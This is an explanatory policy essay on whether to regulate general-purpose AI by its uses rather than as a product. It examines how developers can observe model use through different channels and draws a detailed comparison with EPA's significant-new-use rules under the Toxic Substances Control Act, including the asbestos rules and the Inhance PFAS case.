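# Regulating new uses rather than new products for general-purpose AI

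## What it means to regulate a use rather than a product

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. An office worker may use one to draft emails, a recruiter to rank job applicants, and a patient to ask whether a new pill explains a headache. All three may be using the same model, but the risks differ considerably. A clumsy email does little harm, and the office worker can read it before sending it. An applicant whom the model ranks too low may never learn that a model was involved, and if it tends to rank older applicants low, no single case will show the pattern. The patient may act on wrong advice the same evening.

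A regulator that wants to prevent such harm has to decide whether to focus on the model, its uses, or the company that trained it. It could test the model before release and leave the rest to whoever uses it. It could ignore the model and examine the recruiter's ranking and the patient's advice separately, as two activities that share a component. Or it could examine how the company tests its models and protects them from theft.

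### The product, the use and the firm

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) uses "regulatory target" to mean what a rule is designed to govern. The usual options in AI policy are the product (here, the model), the use, and the firm.

Medicines are the familiar case of product regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the requirements attach first to a particular drug, not to the company that makes it. The nearest AI equivalent in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic computer arithmetic steps (the total is usually called "compute"). A later amendment added the condition that the training compute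 cost at least $100 million. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and releases it or sells access to it, would have had to submit a plan for testing the model and reducing the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. The bill would have covered such a model whether it was used to draft emails or to advise patients.

A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have regulated uses of AI. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. These duties would have applied to developers, distributors and deployers (the organisations that put an AI system to a particular use), unless they were small businesses. A rule of this kind clearly covers ranking job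 applicants and mostly doesn't cover drafting emails, but much depends on the wording because there is no natural boundary between one use and another. For example, a recruiter could ask for a summary of each application instead of a ranking and then sort the summaries by hand, and someone would have to decide whether that is the same use.

Rules for banks and insurers often apply to the firm as a whole, with heavier duties for larger institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch an AI version that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable models. A rule for the firm can cover conduct that isn't specific to a model or a use, such as how a developer vets new employees or stores a valuable algorithm. Lawfare describes another version, under consideration inside the US executive branch, in which a self-regulatory organisation supervised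 by the government would set binding rules for all developers of frontier models, the most capable ones.

The condition that triggers a rule can differ from what the rule requires. For example, a statute could use a model's training compute as the trigger but impose duties covering everything the developer does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) groups possible triggers by the developer's properties, the model's cost, its performance, and its impact, such as the number of commercial users who depend on it. A legislature can also regulate more than one target. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, notes that many fields routinely regulate several stages of a product's life. In Britain, for example, a new car model needs approval before sale, and anyone who wants to carry paying passengers in it needs a separate licence.

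### What makes a model general-purpose

Until a few years ago, most of the AI systems that worried regulators were each built for one task, which the developer knew from the start. For example, to build a system that scores job applications, a developer collected past applications, each with the "right" answer, and trained the system to reproduce those answers. Wang and colleagues note that using such a model for a different task usually meant rebuilding it from scratch.

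Developers train general-purpose models by hiding words in an enormous body of text and having the model fill them in, a method called self-supervision. To do this well across arbitrary text, the model has to form an internal representation that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* accordingly bases the legal definition on generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that, as a rule of thumb, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

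A deployer can easily adapt such a model by writing a new instruction or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Whoever fine-tunes the model doesn't need to know how the original developer built it, and the original developer may not know that it is being fine-tuned. The European Commission treats the party that modifies a model as its new provider (the EU's word for developer) only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most adaptations do not legally create a new model. A new use can therefore begin without a new product, and a regulator that waits for new products will miss it.

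A patient also can't consult a model by itself. Under the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. These may be added by the developer or by a firm the developer doesn't know about.

### How a model reaches its users, and what the developer can see

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to put a model on the market. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, these include software libraries, public repositories, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own computers. For a regulator interested in uses, the most important difference between these routes is how much of the model's use the developer can observe.

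A developer can observe most through its own chat service. OpenAI runs both the model and the website for ChatGPT, so the conversations pass through its computers. Its study of how people use the service drew on more than a million conversations. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the researchers used privacy-preserving methods and reported results only for groups of 100 or more users. Gizmodo reported from the same study that writing, a category that includes emails, made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. A developer can therefore learn in some detail what people ask for, but much less about what they do with the answers. If a recruiter pastes in twelve applications and asks for a ranking, the developer can read the request but can't see whether anyone missed an interview because of it.

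Firms that want a model inside their own software usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send requests to the developer's computers and receive responses. OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain the prompts and responses. Approved customers can have that content left out, though OpenAI reserves the right to end this exclusion for particular models and customers where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even a complete log is limited evidence of how a model is used, because the requests come from the customer's software. The developer may have to guess from the text whether a question about a drug dose comes from a nursing student, a novelist or someone at a patient's bedside.

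Customers can also buy the same kind of access through other companies' cloud services, where the developer may see none of their prompts or outputs. AWS's *Data retention* page for Amazon's Bedrock service says that Amazon does not share customers' prompts or outputs with the developers of the models it hosts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its two successors come with a condition that content be available for human review. Amazon keeps that content for up to 30 days and reviews it itself, so Amazon can check for misuse but the developer cannot.

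Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall the weights after release, and anyone can download, modify and run them on their own computers. A developer might count downloads from its own page, but it cannot see how people then use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that central monitoring is generally impossible. Regulators cannot safely ignore these models, because a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, with the gap narrowing.

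The recruiter and the patient may well encounter the model in a product that another firm has built. That firm will have obtained the model through an API, through a cloud service or as a download, and how much the developer can see of its use depends on which. EU law requires developers to give such firms documentation on matters such as the model's intended tasks, limits and acceptable uses (with an exemption for some open-source models). The developer doesn't learn from this documentation how those firms and their customers use the model. The employer knows that it is ranking applicants but perhaps not which model does the ranking, while the software vendor knows which model it bought. The developer may not know about the employer or the ranking, and Wang and colleagues think many eventual uses are hard or impossible for a developer to foresee.

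### Notice, approval, registration and bans

After choosing what to regulate, a regulator must choose what to require. The lightest requirement that informs it of a specific event is a notice, in which a firm reports what it is doing or about to do. In the simplest version, the firm can proceed without waiting for a reply. EU law requires notices for some AI models. A developer whose model crosses, or is going to cross, 10^25 operations of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk", roughly the potential for harm across the whole EU market. The developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

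Under an approval requirement, a firm may not start until the regulator agrees, so an agency that does nothing has in effect refused. Medicines are regulated this way. It is unclear whether frontier AI models in the United States now are too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asserts in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of these models on criteria it has not specified. If that is accurate, the models are in effect subject to approval without a published test.

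Registration puts a firm, product or activity on an official list, usually with some basic facts about it. Several US states require data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, to register (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A registered broker has told the state that it exists and what kind of data it holds. It may not have told the state about a new customer, which is the kind of thing a notice would cover.

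A ban rules out a use without case-by-case review. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, and several cities have forbidden their police to use facial recognition. These bans apply to uses, so the model behind a banned therapy chatbot can still be used to draft emails in Illinois.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A notice requirement with a compulsory waiting period, during which the regulator may object or impose conditions, is close to an approval requirement. How close depends on what happens if the period ends before the regulator has decided.

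Timing is a separate choice. Regulators can act before any harm occurs, through licensing and compulsory testing, or afterwards, through incident reports and orders to take content down. Curl and Rozenshtein say liability does both, since a court awards damages after an injury but the prospect of paying them can change a firm's behaviour beforehand. They regard early review as more valuable where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy, as with the patient given the wrong advice. But early review requires somebody to predict the harm, and because the technology has so many applications, the prediction may be wrong or the resulting rule too broad. Waiting lets a regulator learn from real cases, but the people harmed in them must then seek compensation through a process that can be slow and costly, and many will not be able to afford a lawyer.

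The hiring example shows why the two kinds of review are hard to separate in practice. A regulator can limit how far a ranking tool may favour one group over another, and the vendor can test the tool against that limit before sale. But only data from actual use can establish whether the tool stays within the limit for a particular employer's applicants.

### The comparison with chemicals

Chemicals raise the same problem. A solvent inside a sealed reactor should reach nobody's lungs, but if the same solvent is sold in a spray can, the person using it breathes it in. The new use changes who is exposed to the solvent and how, without changing its toxicity. When a firm first brings a chemical to market, a reviewer can judge the uses that the firm has in mind, but a different firm may think of the spray can ten years later. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 therefore allows the Environmental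 Protection Agency (EPA) to name "significant new uses" of a substance, which no firm may begin until it has notified the agency and the agency has reviewed the use.

Whether a duty of that kind would suit general-purpose AI models depends partly on how well it has worked for chemicals, where regulators and courts have had fifty years to find its weak points. It also depends on whether anyone in the chain between the developer and the patient can tell that a new use has begun, and could fairly be required to report it.

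## How US law requires notice before a significant new use of a chemical

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), 15 U.S.C. § 2604, imposes a duty to notify EPA and wait for its review. The duty applies to chemicals that are new to the US market and to significant new uses. Congress substantially amended the notice requirements in 2016.

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers new chemicals automatically, with some exemptions, but it covers new uses only where EPA has named them in a regulation, chemical by chemical. If a firm wants to put an old solvent into a spray can and no regulation mentions spraying that solvent, section 5 does not require the firm to tell anyone.

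### The notice for a new chemical

EPA keeps an inventory of the chemicals in US commerce, and any chemical not on it counts as new. A firm must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before first making or importing a new chemical. The notice must cover the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the amount the firm expects to make, the number of workers who will be exposed to it, and the method of disposal. The firm must also submit any health and environmental data it has, and describe any other data it knows of or could reasonably find.

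A company does not usually have to run new tests before notifying EPA about a new chemical. EPA therefore often judges the chemical by comparing it with similar ones whose effects are better known. If the comparison raises concerns, EPA can restrict the chemical until somebody produces better data.

### When a use counts as significant and new

To designate a significant new use, EPA has to issue a regulation called a significant new use rule. Before doing so it must consider "all relevant factors", and the statute lists four of them:

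- the projected volume of manufacturing and processing of the chemical;
- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure of people or the environment;
- how far the use increases the magnitude and duration of that exposure;
- the reasonably anticipated manner and methods of manufacturing, processing, distributing and disposing of the chemical.

All four factors concern quantity, handling and exposure. EPA also considers toxicity, though it is not on the list. Selling the solvent in a spray can would matter under the second factor because people would inhale it, and under the third if they used it for hours at a time. The statute sets no thresholds and no method for weighing the factors, so EPA has considerable discretion to decide what is significant.

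EPA also doesn't have to show that the use is dangerous to issue the rule. According to EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-1)* (2026), a proposal covering a batch of recently reviewed chemicals, issuing such a rule "is not a risk determination itself". The rule only requires firms to notify EPA before they start the use, and EPA assesses the risk when it receives a notice.

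EPA publishes each proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments before publishing a final version. In recent batches, the comment period has been about 30 days. One batch was proposed on 4 April 2025 and took effect nine months later, on 5 January 2026. It covered 35 chemicals, according to *EPA Publishes Multiple Significant New Use Rules* (2025), a notice from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. The public comments led to one change, an extra hazard warning about respiratory sensitisation for one chemical.

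The use must also be new, which EPA takes to mean that nobody is already engaged in it. Because a rule takes months to complete, EPA uses the day it publishes the proposal as the cut-off. EPA (2025) explains in the final rule for the same 35 chemicals that, if the cut-off came later, a firm could read the proposal, start the use while EPA was still considering comments, and so prevent EPA from finalising the rule. Under the policy in place since 1990, a firm that starts after the cut-off must stop when the final rule takes effect, and can resume only after filing a notice and going through the review.

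EPA leaves a use out of the rule, however risky, if it was under way on the cut-off date and has not ceased by the time the agency issues the final rule. To restrict an ongoing use, EPA normally has to use section 6 of the act, which covers chemicals that present an unreasonable risk and requires much more of the agency than a notice rule does.

In these batch rules, EPA largely infers that a use is not ongoing. It reasons that an order already bars the firm that first notified it of the chemical from that use, and that other firms are unlikely to have started because the chemical's identity is often a trade secret. This inference is reasonable for a chemical that has just reached the market but much weaker for older chemicals. In the Inhance case, which concerned an existing use that nobody had reported, a federal appeals court rejected EPA's view of what "new" means.

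### What happens after a firm files

A firm that wants to begin a listed use must file a significant new use notice at least 90 days beforehand. The form and the data rules are the same as for a new chemical. EPA warns that filing without test data may make restrictions more likely, and it encourages firms to discuss possible tests with it early. It estimates the total cost of a notice at $45,496 for a large business, of which $37,000 is the fee, and $14,976 for a small one. The paperwork takes between 30 and 170 hours.

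EPA must publish the uses described in a notice within five working days of receiving it, usually with a generic name for the chemical. EPA may extend the 90-day review by up to 90 more days for good cause. The review must end in a finding, and the possible findings are the same for a new chemical and a significant new use.

| EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical or new use presents an unreasonable risk. | EPA must restrict it as far as necessary to protect against the risk, through an order or through a proposed rule that takes effect immediately. |
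| The available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation of its effects. | EPA must issue an order that bans or limits the activity as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. |
| Without sufficient information for such an evaluation, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. | The same kind of order. |
| Production is or will be substantial, and either substantial quantities enter or may reasonably be expected to enter the environment, or human exposure is or may be significant or substantial. | The same kind of order. |
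| The chemical or new use is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. | The firm may start at once, even if part of the review period remains, and EPA publishes its finding. |

The middle three findings let EPA act without first proving harm, either because it lacks information about a chemical or because the chemical will be produced on a large scale. When EPA judges whether a risk is unreasonable, it must ignore costs and consider groups who are especially exposed or susceptible, such as workers who handle the chemical every day.

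Most orders issued for lack of information are "consent orders", which EPA negotiates with the firm. According to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*, an order typically contains some or all of a standard set of conditions, including protective equipment, limits on workplace exposure, hazard warnings, restrictions on distribution and use, limits on releases, and record-keeping. An order may also require tests once production reaches a certain volume, so that the firm can start selling the chemical and pay for the tests out of an established business.

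The filing, which the statute calls a notice, works much more like an application for approval. Until 2016 a firm could go ahead if EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Now it must wait until EPA has made a finding and taken any action the finding requires. If EPA is late, as it often has been, the firm must still wait, though EPA has to refund the fee unless the firm caused the delay.

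### Why a new-use rule usually follows an order

An order binds only the firm that filed the notice. Once that firm begins production and the chemical is added to the inventory, the chemical is no longer new, and a competitor can make it without filing a premanufacture notice. Without a further rule, the first firm would have to supply respirators and keep the chemical out of rivers, while the competitor would have neither duty under section 5.

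EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule, which designates any activity that departs from the order's conditions as a significant new use. A competitor can start without filing a significant new use notice if it accepts the conditions, but must file one and wait before departing from them. Since 2016, the statute has required EPA to consider such a rule within 90 days of an order and either begin the rulemaking or publish its reasons for not doing so.

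This law reviews both new products and new uses, and its review of new uses usually grows out of its review of a new product. The most recent batch is typical. Salley (2026), in *EPA proposes advance-notice rules for 19 industrial chemicals*, reports that each of the 19 chemicals in a proposal of 2 November 2026 had already been through a premanufacture notice and was under an order. One is a paint-coating ingredient, graphene platelets, which EPA fears could overload the lungs. EPA already had a file on each chemical describing its intended use and listing precautions, so it did not have to search the economy for worrying uses.

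The word "use" also has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. A firm can start a significant new use by leaving out a precaution, even if it still makes the same product for the same customers. In the hiring example, the equivalent would be an employer that kept ranking applicants with the same model but stopped having a person check the results.

EPA can also write a new-use rule when it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk as the firm intends to use it, but that other activities would raise concerns. The agency can write a rule for a chemical that has been on the market for decades, without any recent notice or order, as it did for asbestos in 2019.

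For a time EPA also issued some rules before completing its review of the new chemical. A version of EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* archived in January 2021 explains that if the agency could foresee a troubling use that the firm did not intend, it could put that use in a new-use rule, clear the intended use, and postpone detailed analysis of the troubling one until someone wanted to pursue it. The current page no longer lists this practice. The practice would have saved the agency from studying uses that might never happen, but the clearance then depended on firms noticing when they had reached a listed use and reporting it.

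### Who has to file

The duty to file falls on firms that make, import or process a listed chemical for commercial purposes. Processing means preparing the chemical, or a mixture containing it, for distribution after manufacture. For example, a company that mixes a solvent into a cleaning product is a processor. For imports, the "principal importer" files. This is roughly the first US firm to specify the chemical and the amount, knowing that it is for a significant new use.

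A consumer who uses a cleaner containing the chemical has no duty under these rules. EPA controls that exposure through the firms that make and sell the product. A business that only uses the chemical doesn't have to file a notice either, but it breaks the law if it knew or had reason to know that the chemical was made or processed in violation of the rules.

The filing requirement exempts small quantities for research, approved test marketing, impurities, some by-products, and chemicals that a firm makes or processes solely for export under the required label. Firms that import or process a chemical as part of a finished article are also normally exempt. EPA can remove this last exemption if it finds that the reasonable potential for exposure through the article justifies a notice.

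Permission to begin a new use also applies only to the firm that filed. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* explains that other firms must still file until EPA amends the rule to allow the new use generally. This includes the filer's customers if they process the chemical. A manufacturer and its customers can submit a joint notice to avoid duplicate filings.

### What a supplier owes when its customers may start a listed use

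A manufacturer may have no plans for a listed use but sell to dozens of firms that might. The Code of Federal Regulations deals with this in title 40, section 721.5 (40 CFR 721.5), which the eCFR carries online. By default, anyone who makes or processes a listed chemical and intends to distribute it must file a significant new use notice. The supplier escapes this duty if it can document at least one of three things about each customer:

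- it has told the customer in writing which regulation covers the chemical and what the listed uses are;
- the customer already knows about that regulation;
- the customer cannot undertake any of the listed uses.

A letter to each customer is therefore enough in most cases. But if the supplier knows, when it sells the chemical, that a customer intends to begin a listed use without filing a notice, the supplier must file one itself.

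If the supplier learns after the first deliveries that a customer has begun a listed use without filing a notice, it must stop supplying that customer and file a notice for the use, unless it takes three steps. Within 15 working days of finding out, it must notify the customer and EPA's enforcement office in writing of what the customer is doing. Within another 15 working days, it must receive a written assurance that the customer understands the rule and will not engage in the use. It must then promptly send EPA a copy of the assurance.

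The regulation also requires the supplier to stop deliveries immediately and tell EPA if it learns that the customer is engaging in the use despite that assurance. The supplier can resume deliveries only when one of the two firms has filed and the review is over, or when EPA says it may. If EPA discovers the breach and notifies the supplier, the supplier must also stop deliveries until one of the firms has filed and completed the review.

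These duties depend on what the supplier knows. Section 721.5 doesn't require suppliers to inspect their customers' plants or ask for regular reports, so a supplier that never asks may never have to act. But a supplier that learns of a significant new use can put pressure on the customer by stopping deliveries, because the customer usually needs more of the chemical. An AI developer that sells access through an API could cut a customer off in a similar way, but not if it has published the model's weights, because the customer could run its own copy.

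Trade secrecy makes it even harder for firms to know whether a new-use rule applies to them. A processor need not file if it can document that it doesn't know the chemical's specific identity and doesn't know that a new-use rule covers it. Sometimes the listed use is itself confidential, so a firm may be unable to tell from the published rule whether its plans are covered. The firm can ask EPA, but it must first show that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical by submitting a signed statement, a description of its research, and laboratory data identifying the substance. EPA must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete request. EPA recommends that buyers of a secret chemical get the seller to certify that the intended use is not a significant new use.

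### Example: an ingredient of spray-foam insulation

One chemical in the batch that EPA proposed on 10 June 2026 is a polymer made from soybean oil and waste plastic (premanufacture notice P-23-78). The firm that filed the notice wants to use it in spray foam insulation for buildings. Installers make the foam by spraying together two liquids, which react and harden. The polymer would go into one of the liquids.

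From the polymer's structure, EPA expected possible lung damage and irritation of the eyes and airways. Test data on breakdown products and on residues of the raw materials raised further concerns, including harm to the nervous system and to reproduction. EPA also predicted harm to aquatic life at concentrations above 58 parts per billion. It concluded that the information was insufficient for a reasoned evaluation and that the polymer may present an unreasonable risk. It issued an order, effective on 18 September 2025, with these conditions:

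- workers must wear protective equipment where the polymer could touch their skin;
- where they could inhale it, they must wear a certified respirator with a protection factor of at least 1,000, meaning that the air they breathe should contain at most a thousandth of the concentration outside the mask;
- nobody may use the polymer in a consumer product or process it for one;
- it may go only into the specified liquid, below a confidential concentration, and only where the spraying process makes the two liquids react instantly and completely;
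- no release may raise its concentration in surface water above 58 parts per billion;
- labels and safety data sheets must carry warnings about health and the environment.

Under the proposed rule, operating without these protections would be a significant new use for every other firm. A second manufacturer planning to make the same polymer for the same foam would have to file a notice and wait for EPA's finding if its respirators had a protection factor of 50, or if its waste water would raise the concentration in a river to 70 parts per billion. A third firm that wanted to sell the polymer in a do-it-yourself kit would be starting a new use in the everyday sense as well as the legal one.

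These conditions are precise enough to check without judging whether a change is "significant". A plant manager can look up a respirator's rating, and an engineer can estimate a concentration in a river. The main exception is the limit on the polymer's concentration in the liquid, which outsiders can learn only through EPA's inquiry procedure.

EPA published the proposal almost nine months after the order took effect and set the cut-off at the date of publication, which left a gap. If the polymer had been added to the inventory during those months, another firm could have begun using it without the order's protections and then claimed an ongoing use. EPA considers this highly unlikely, and it is probably right, because the polymer is a specialised chemical with one known producer.

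An April 2026 proposal on two battery cathode materials reaches further along the supply chain. The Federal Register's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-2)* (2026) would treat using either material in anything other than batteries as a significant new use. It counts recycling as processing, so a recycler handling either material would have to meet conditions such as 99% effective dust controls. Complete batteries are exempt as finished articles, but the exemption ends once someone shreds them. A label on the battery or its packaging would have to mention the restrictions, because the recycler may open the battery years after the sale and will probably never have dealt with the firm that made the material.

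### Example: asbestos products that had left the market

Asbestos came under a new-use rule by a different route. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the ban in 1991. The surviving part covered products that had already left the market by 1989 and products not yet invented. Manufacturers later stopped making many of the remaining products voluntarily, but nothing in TSCA prevented them from starting again.

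In April 2019 EPA made the return of these asbestos products a significant new use. The rule named vinyl floor tiles, roofing felt, cement products, pipeline wrap, adhesives and reinforced plastics, among others, and covered any other use that was neither ongoing nor already banned. A firm that wanted to bring back asbestos floor tiles would have to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance and wait for a finding. EPA also removed the exemption for finished articles, which would have let importers bring in the tiles without notifying the agency.

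Critics, including the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, wanted a ban. They argued that a notice rule implied EPA might one day approve products containing a known cause of cancer, and that it left the decision to whichever officials were in charge when a firm applied. EPA replied that it previously had no way to stop the discontinued products from coming back, and that the rule would let it review and prohibit any plan to bring them back.

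The critics were right that the notice rule gave weaker protection than a ban, because it puts off the decision until a firm files. But it was still an improvement, since before 2019 a firm could have restarted production without telling EPA. The agency would also find it hard to conclude that asbestos floor tiles are not likely to present an unreasonable risk, particularly as it is not allowed to consider costs. The critics' better point was that EPA could have pursued a ban on the discontinued uses as well. A ban would have taken longer, but the notice rule could have protected the public while EPA worked on it.

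The rule could not restrict asbestos uses that were ongoing in 2019, so EPA had to use section 6 for those. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in US commerce. The ban covers the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, along with sheet gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, replacement vehicle brakes and other gaskets (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). The phase-out periods run from months to years. EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but stopped that July.

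The ban is still in force. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it, including those from groups that thought it too weak. Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained that none of the challengers had properly shown that the ban, or its gaps, injured them or their members, so the court did not decide whether EPA had justified the ban.

That leaves some doubt about how secure such bans are. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two months earlier the same court had struck down EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the risk finding behind it. Engelhardt called that rule similar to the asbestos ban but declined to discuss what the earlier decision would mean for future cases.

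Asbestos thus comes under two rules. A firm that wants to revive a discontinued product covered by the 2019 rule has to give notice, and a firm that was still using chrysotile in a way listed in the 2024 rule has to stop on schedule. Neither rule requires anyone to remove asbestos already in older buildings.

### How many rules and notices there are

EPA says more than 1,000 chemicals are under significant new use rules. The total is growing quickly. AIHA counted final rules for 35 chemicals and proposed rules for another 89 in one week of November 2025. EPA finalised further batches in May 2026 and proposed more in April, June and November.

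Firms file very few notices under these rules. EPA received 7 in fiscal year 2020, 9 in each of the next two years, 23 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. The five-year total of 55 works out to about one notice a year for every hundred chemicals under a rule. Only a fraction of the notices came from small businesses.

EPA cites these figures as evidence that the rules impose little burden, and they are good evidence that the rules create little paperwork. They are much weaker evidence about whether the rules work. Most firms may be keeping to the listed conditions, as EPA wants. Some may have dropped a worthwhile use because of the fee, the delay and the risk of an order. Others may have started a listed use without filing because they hoped not to be caught or didn't know about the rule, and the count would not include them.

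## Inhance and the existing use that nobody had reported

A firm can also fail to file because it doesn't know it makes the listed chemical. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, apparently didn't know for decades. Since 1983 it has used the same process to treat plastic containers with fluorine, which forms a barrier that keeps the contents in and other substances out. Inhance has 11 US facilities and treats about 200 million containers a year, commonly for pesticides, fuel or cleaning products, according to *Judge rejects enviro push for EPA ban on some forever chemicals production*, a news report on the website of the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER).

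The process also produces PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly. Some, such as PFOA, are "long-chain" PFAS, which build up in the body. EPA links long-term exposure to cancer, liver and heart harm, and immune and developmental damage in infants and children. EPA relied on a significant new use rule to try to stop Inhance from making these chemicals, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether a 40-year-old process could be a new use.

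### How EPA came to apply the rule to Inhance

The Fifth Circuit's *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024) concerned a new-use rule for long-chain PFAS that EPA proposed in January 2015. For some of these chemicals, the proposal covered any use that would not continue after 2015. It also covered others that, as far as EPA knew, nobody was using. EPA said it would not designate ongoing uses as new, but it relied on firms to report them.

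The proposal listed industries that the rule might affect, including carpet mills, makers of yarn and thread, upholstery cleaners, chemical manufacturers and petroleum refineries. The list, which EPA described as incomplete, did not mention firms that fluorinate plastic or any industry that shares their official classification code.

EPA published the final rule in July 2020. It had reviewed the ongoing uses that firms had reported and excluded those from the rule. The list of excluded uses was longer than before but still left out fluorination, and Inhance had reported nothing. Nobody challenged the rule in court.

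Two months later, EPA learned that a mosquito insecticide contained PFAS. According to EPA's timeline (2024), its scientists traced the PFAS to the insecticide's container, which Inhance had fluorinated. In March 2021 the agency announced that PFAS could migrate from such containers into the liquid inside and keep migrating over time.

In March 2022 EPA sent Inhance a notice of violation for making four PFAS without first filing a significant new use notice. EPA said the company could either change the process so that it no longer produced PFAS or temporarily stop fluorinating the products concerned. Inhance did neither. In December 2022 it filed notices covering nine PFAS, while insisting that the rule did not apply to it. The government sued Inhance in a federal court in Pennsylvania the same month.

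EPA finished its review a year later and issued two orders. It found that PFOA and two related chemicals, PFNA and PFDA, presented an unreasonable risk that it could prevent only by prohibiting their manufacture. It found that the other six might present such a risk, and told Inhance to stop making them at least until the company had done more tests. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it. The Fifth Circuit put the orders on hold during an expedited appeal and vacated both on 21 March 2024.

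### Two meanings of "new"

The Toxic Substances Control Act defines neither "new" nor "significant new use", so both sides relied on dictionary definitions. Inhance argued that something is new if it has recently come into existence or did not previously exist. EPA preferred "not previously known", a definition it found in dictionaries from 1976 and 1978, close to the date of the act. On EPA's reading, a significant new use is one that the agency did not previously know about.

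Inhance's definition depends on when the use began, which was 1983, while EPA's depends on when the agency found out about it, which was after the rule became final.

EPA also argued that the court should not consider the question, because Inhance was using an appeal against the orders to attack the 2020 rule. The court disagreed, reasoning that if section 5 gave EPA no authority over an existing process, EPA had no authority to issue the orders either.

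The court relied first on the text and structure of the act. Section 5 requires a firm to notify EPA "before" it begins manufacturing or processing for a new use. Two of the four factors that EPA must consider concern the "projected" volume and the "reasonably anticipated" methods of production, which also suggests a future use. Inhance could not have met the deadline, because to file 90 days before starting its process, it would have had to notify EPA more than three decades before the agency proposed the rule.

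The structure of the act supports the same reading. Section 6 covers all chemicals, including those in long-established uses, and requires EPA to weigh the effects of a restriction on businesses and the economy. If EPA could treat an old use as new because the agency hadn't known about it, it could avoid that weighing. Judge Cory Wilson, who wrote the opinion, thought this would undermine section 6 and defy common sense.

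The second ground was fair notice, the principle that the government must tell people what a rule requires before penalising them for breaking it. US courts derive it from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The court found that neither Inhance nor EPA had known, when EPA made the rule, that the process created PFAS, and that nothing in the list of industries would have alerted the company. Inhance would have needed "the aid of a psychic" to know that it should report its process. The court said that EPA's reading raised serious constitutional concerns, which were a further reason to prefer the other reading, but it did not hold that EPA had violated the Constitution.

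Only two of the three judges adopted this reasoning. The third, Judge Graves, agreed that EPA should lose but did not join the opinion.

The court was slightly generous to Inhance in writing that neither side knew about the PFAS until March 2022, because EPA had made its announcement about the containers a year earlier. The difference could matter in a dispute over what Inhance should have done in 2021. It doesn't solve the problem with EPA's reading, because the chance to report an ongoing use had passed by July 2020, before either date.

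### Why the choice between section 5 and section 6 mattered

Under section 5, EPA could ban the nine chemicals through orders addressed to one company, without weighing what the ban would cost.

If EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, section 6 requires it to write a rule, and in doing so to consider the chemical's harms and benefits and the economic consequences of restricting it. EPA's later request for comment, the Federal Register's *Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Risk Management* (2024), shows what this involves for fluorinated containers. EPA must consider whether feasible alternatives exist, set compliance dates, and decide whether to exempt any uses, such as those critical to national security or the economy. The rule must go as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk, even if that is costly, but costs can affect which restrictions EPA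 chooses and how soon firms must comply.

These questions are worth asking about an established business. Customers have built their packaging around Inhance's containers, and some of the containers may be used in medical devices or critical infrastructure. An order to stop the process immediately could have left those customers without a substitute. A firm that hasn't started yet has no such customers, so it was reasonable for Congress to let EPA act faster against new uses.

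However, the choice of section also determines whether a firm can continue while EPA works. The firm must wait during a section 5 review, but it can carry on during a section 6 rulemaking, and the people who use its products continue to be exposed. By the time of the court's decision, EPA had concluded that three of these chemicals were highly toxic and that only a ban would be enough. The court stressed that EPA could still regulate the process under section 6, which Inhance conceded, but the agency would have to start again under the slower procedure.

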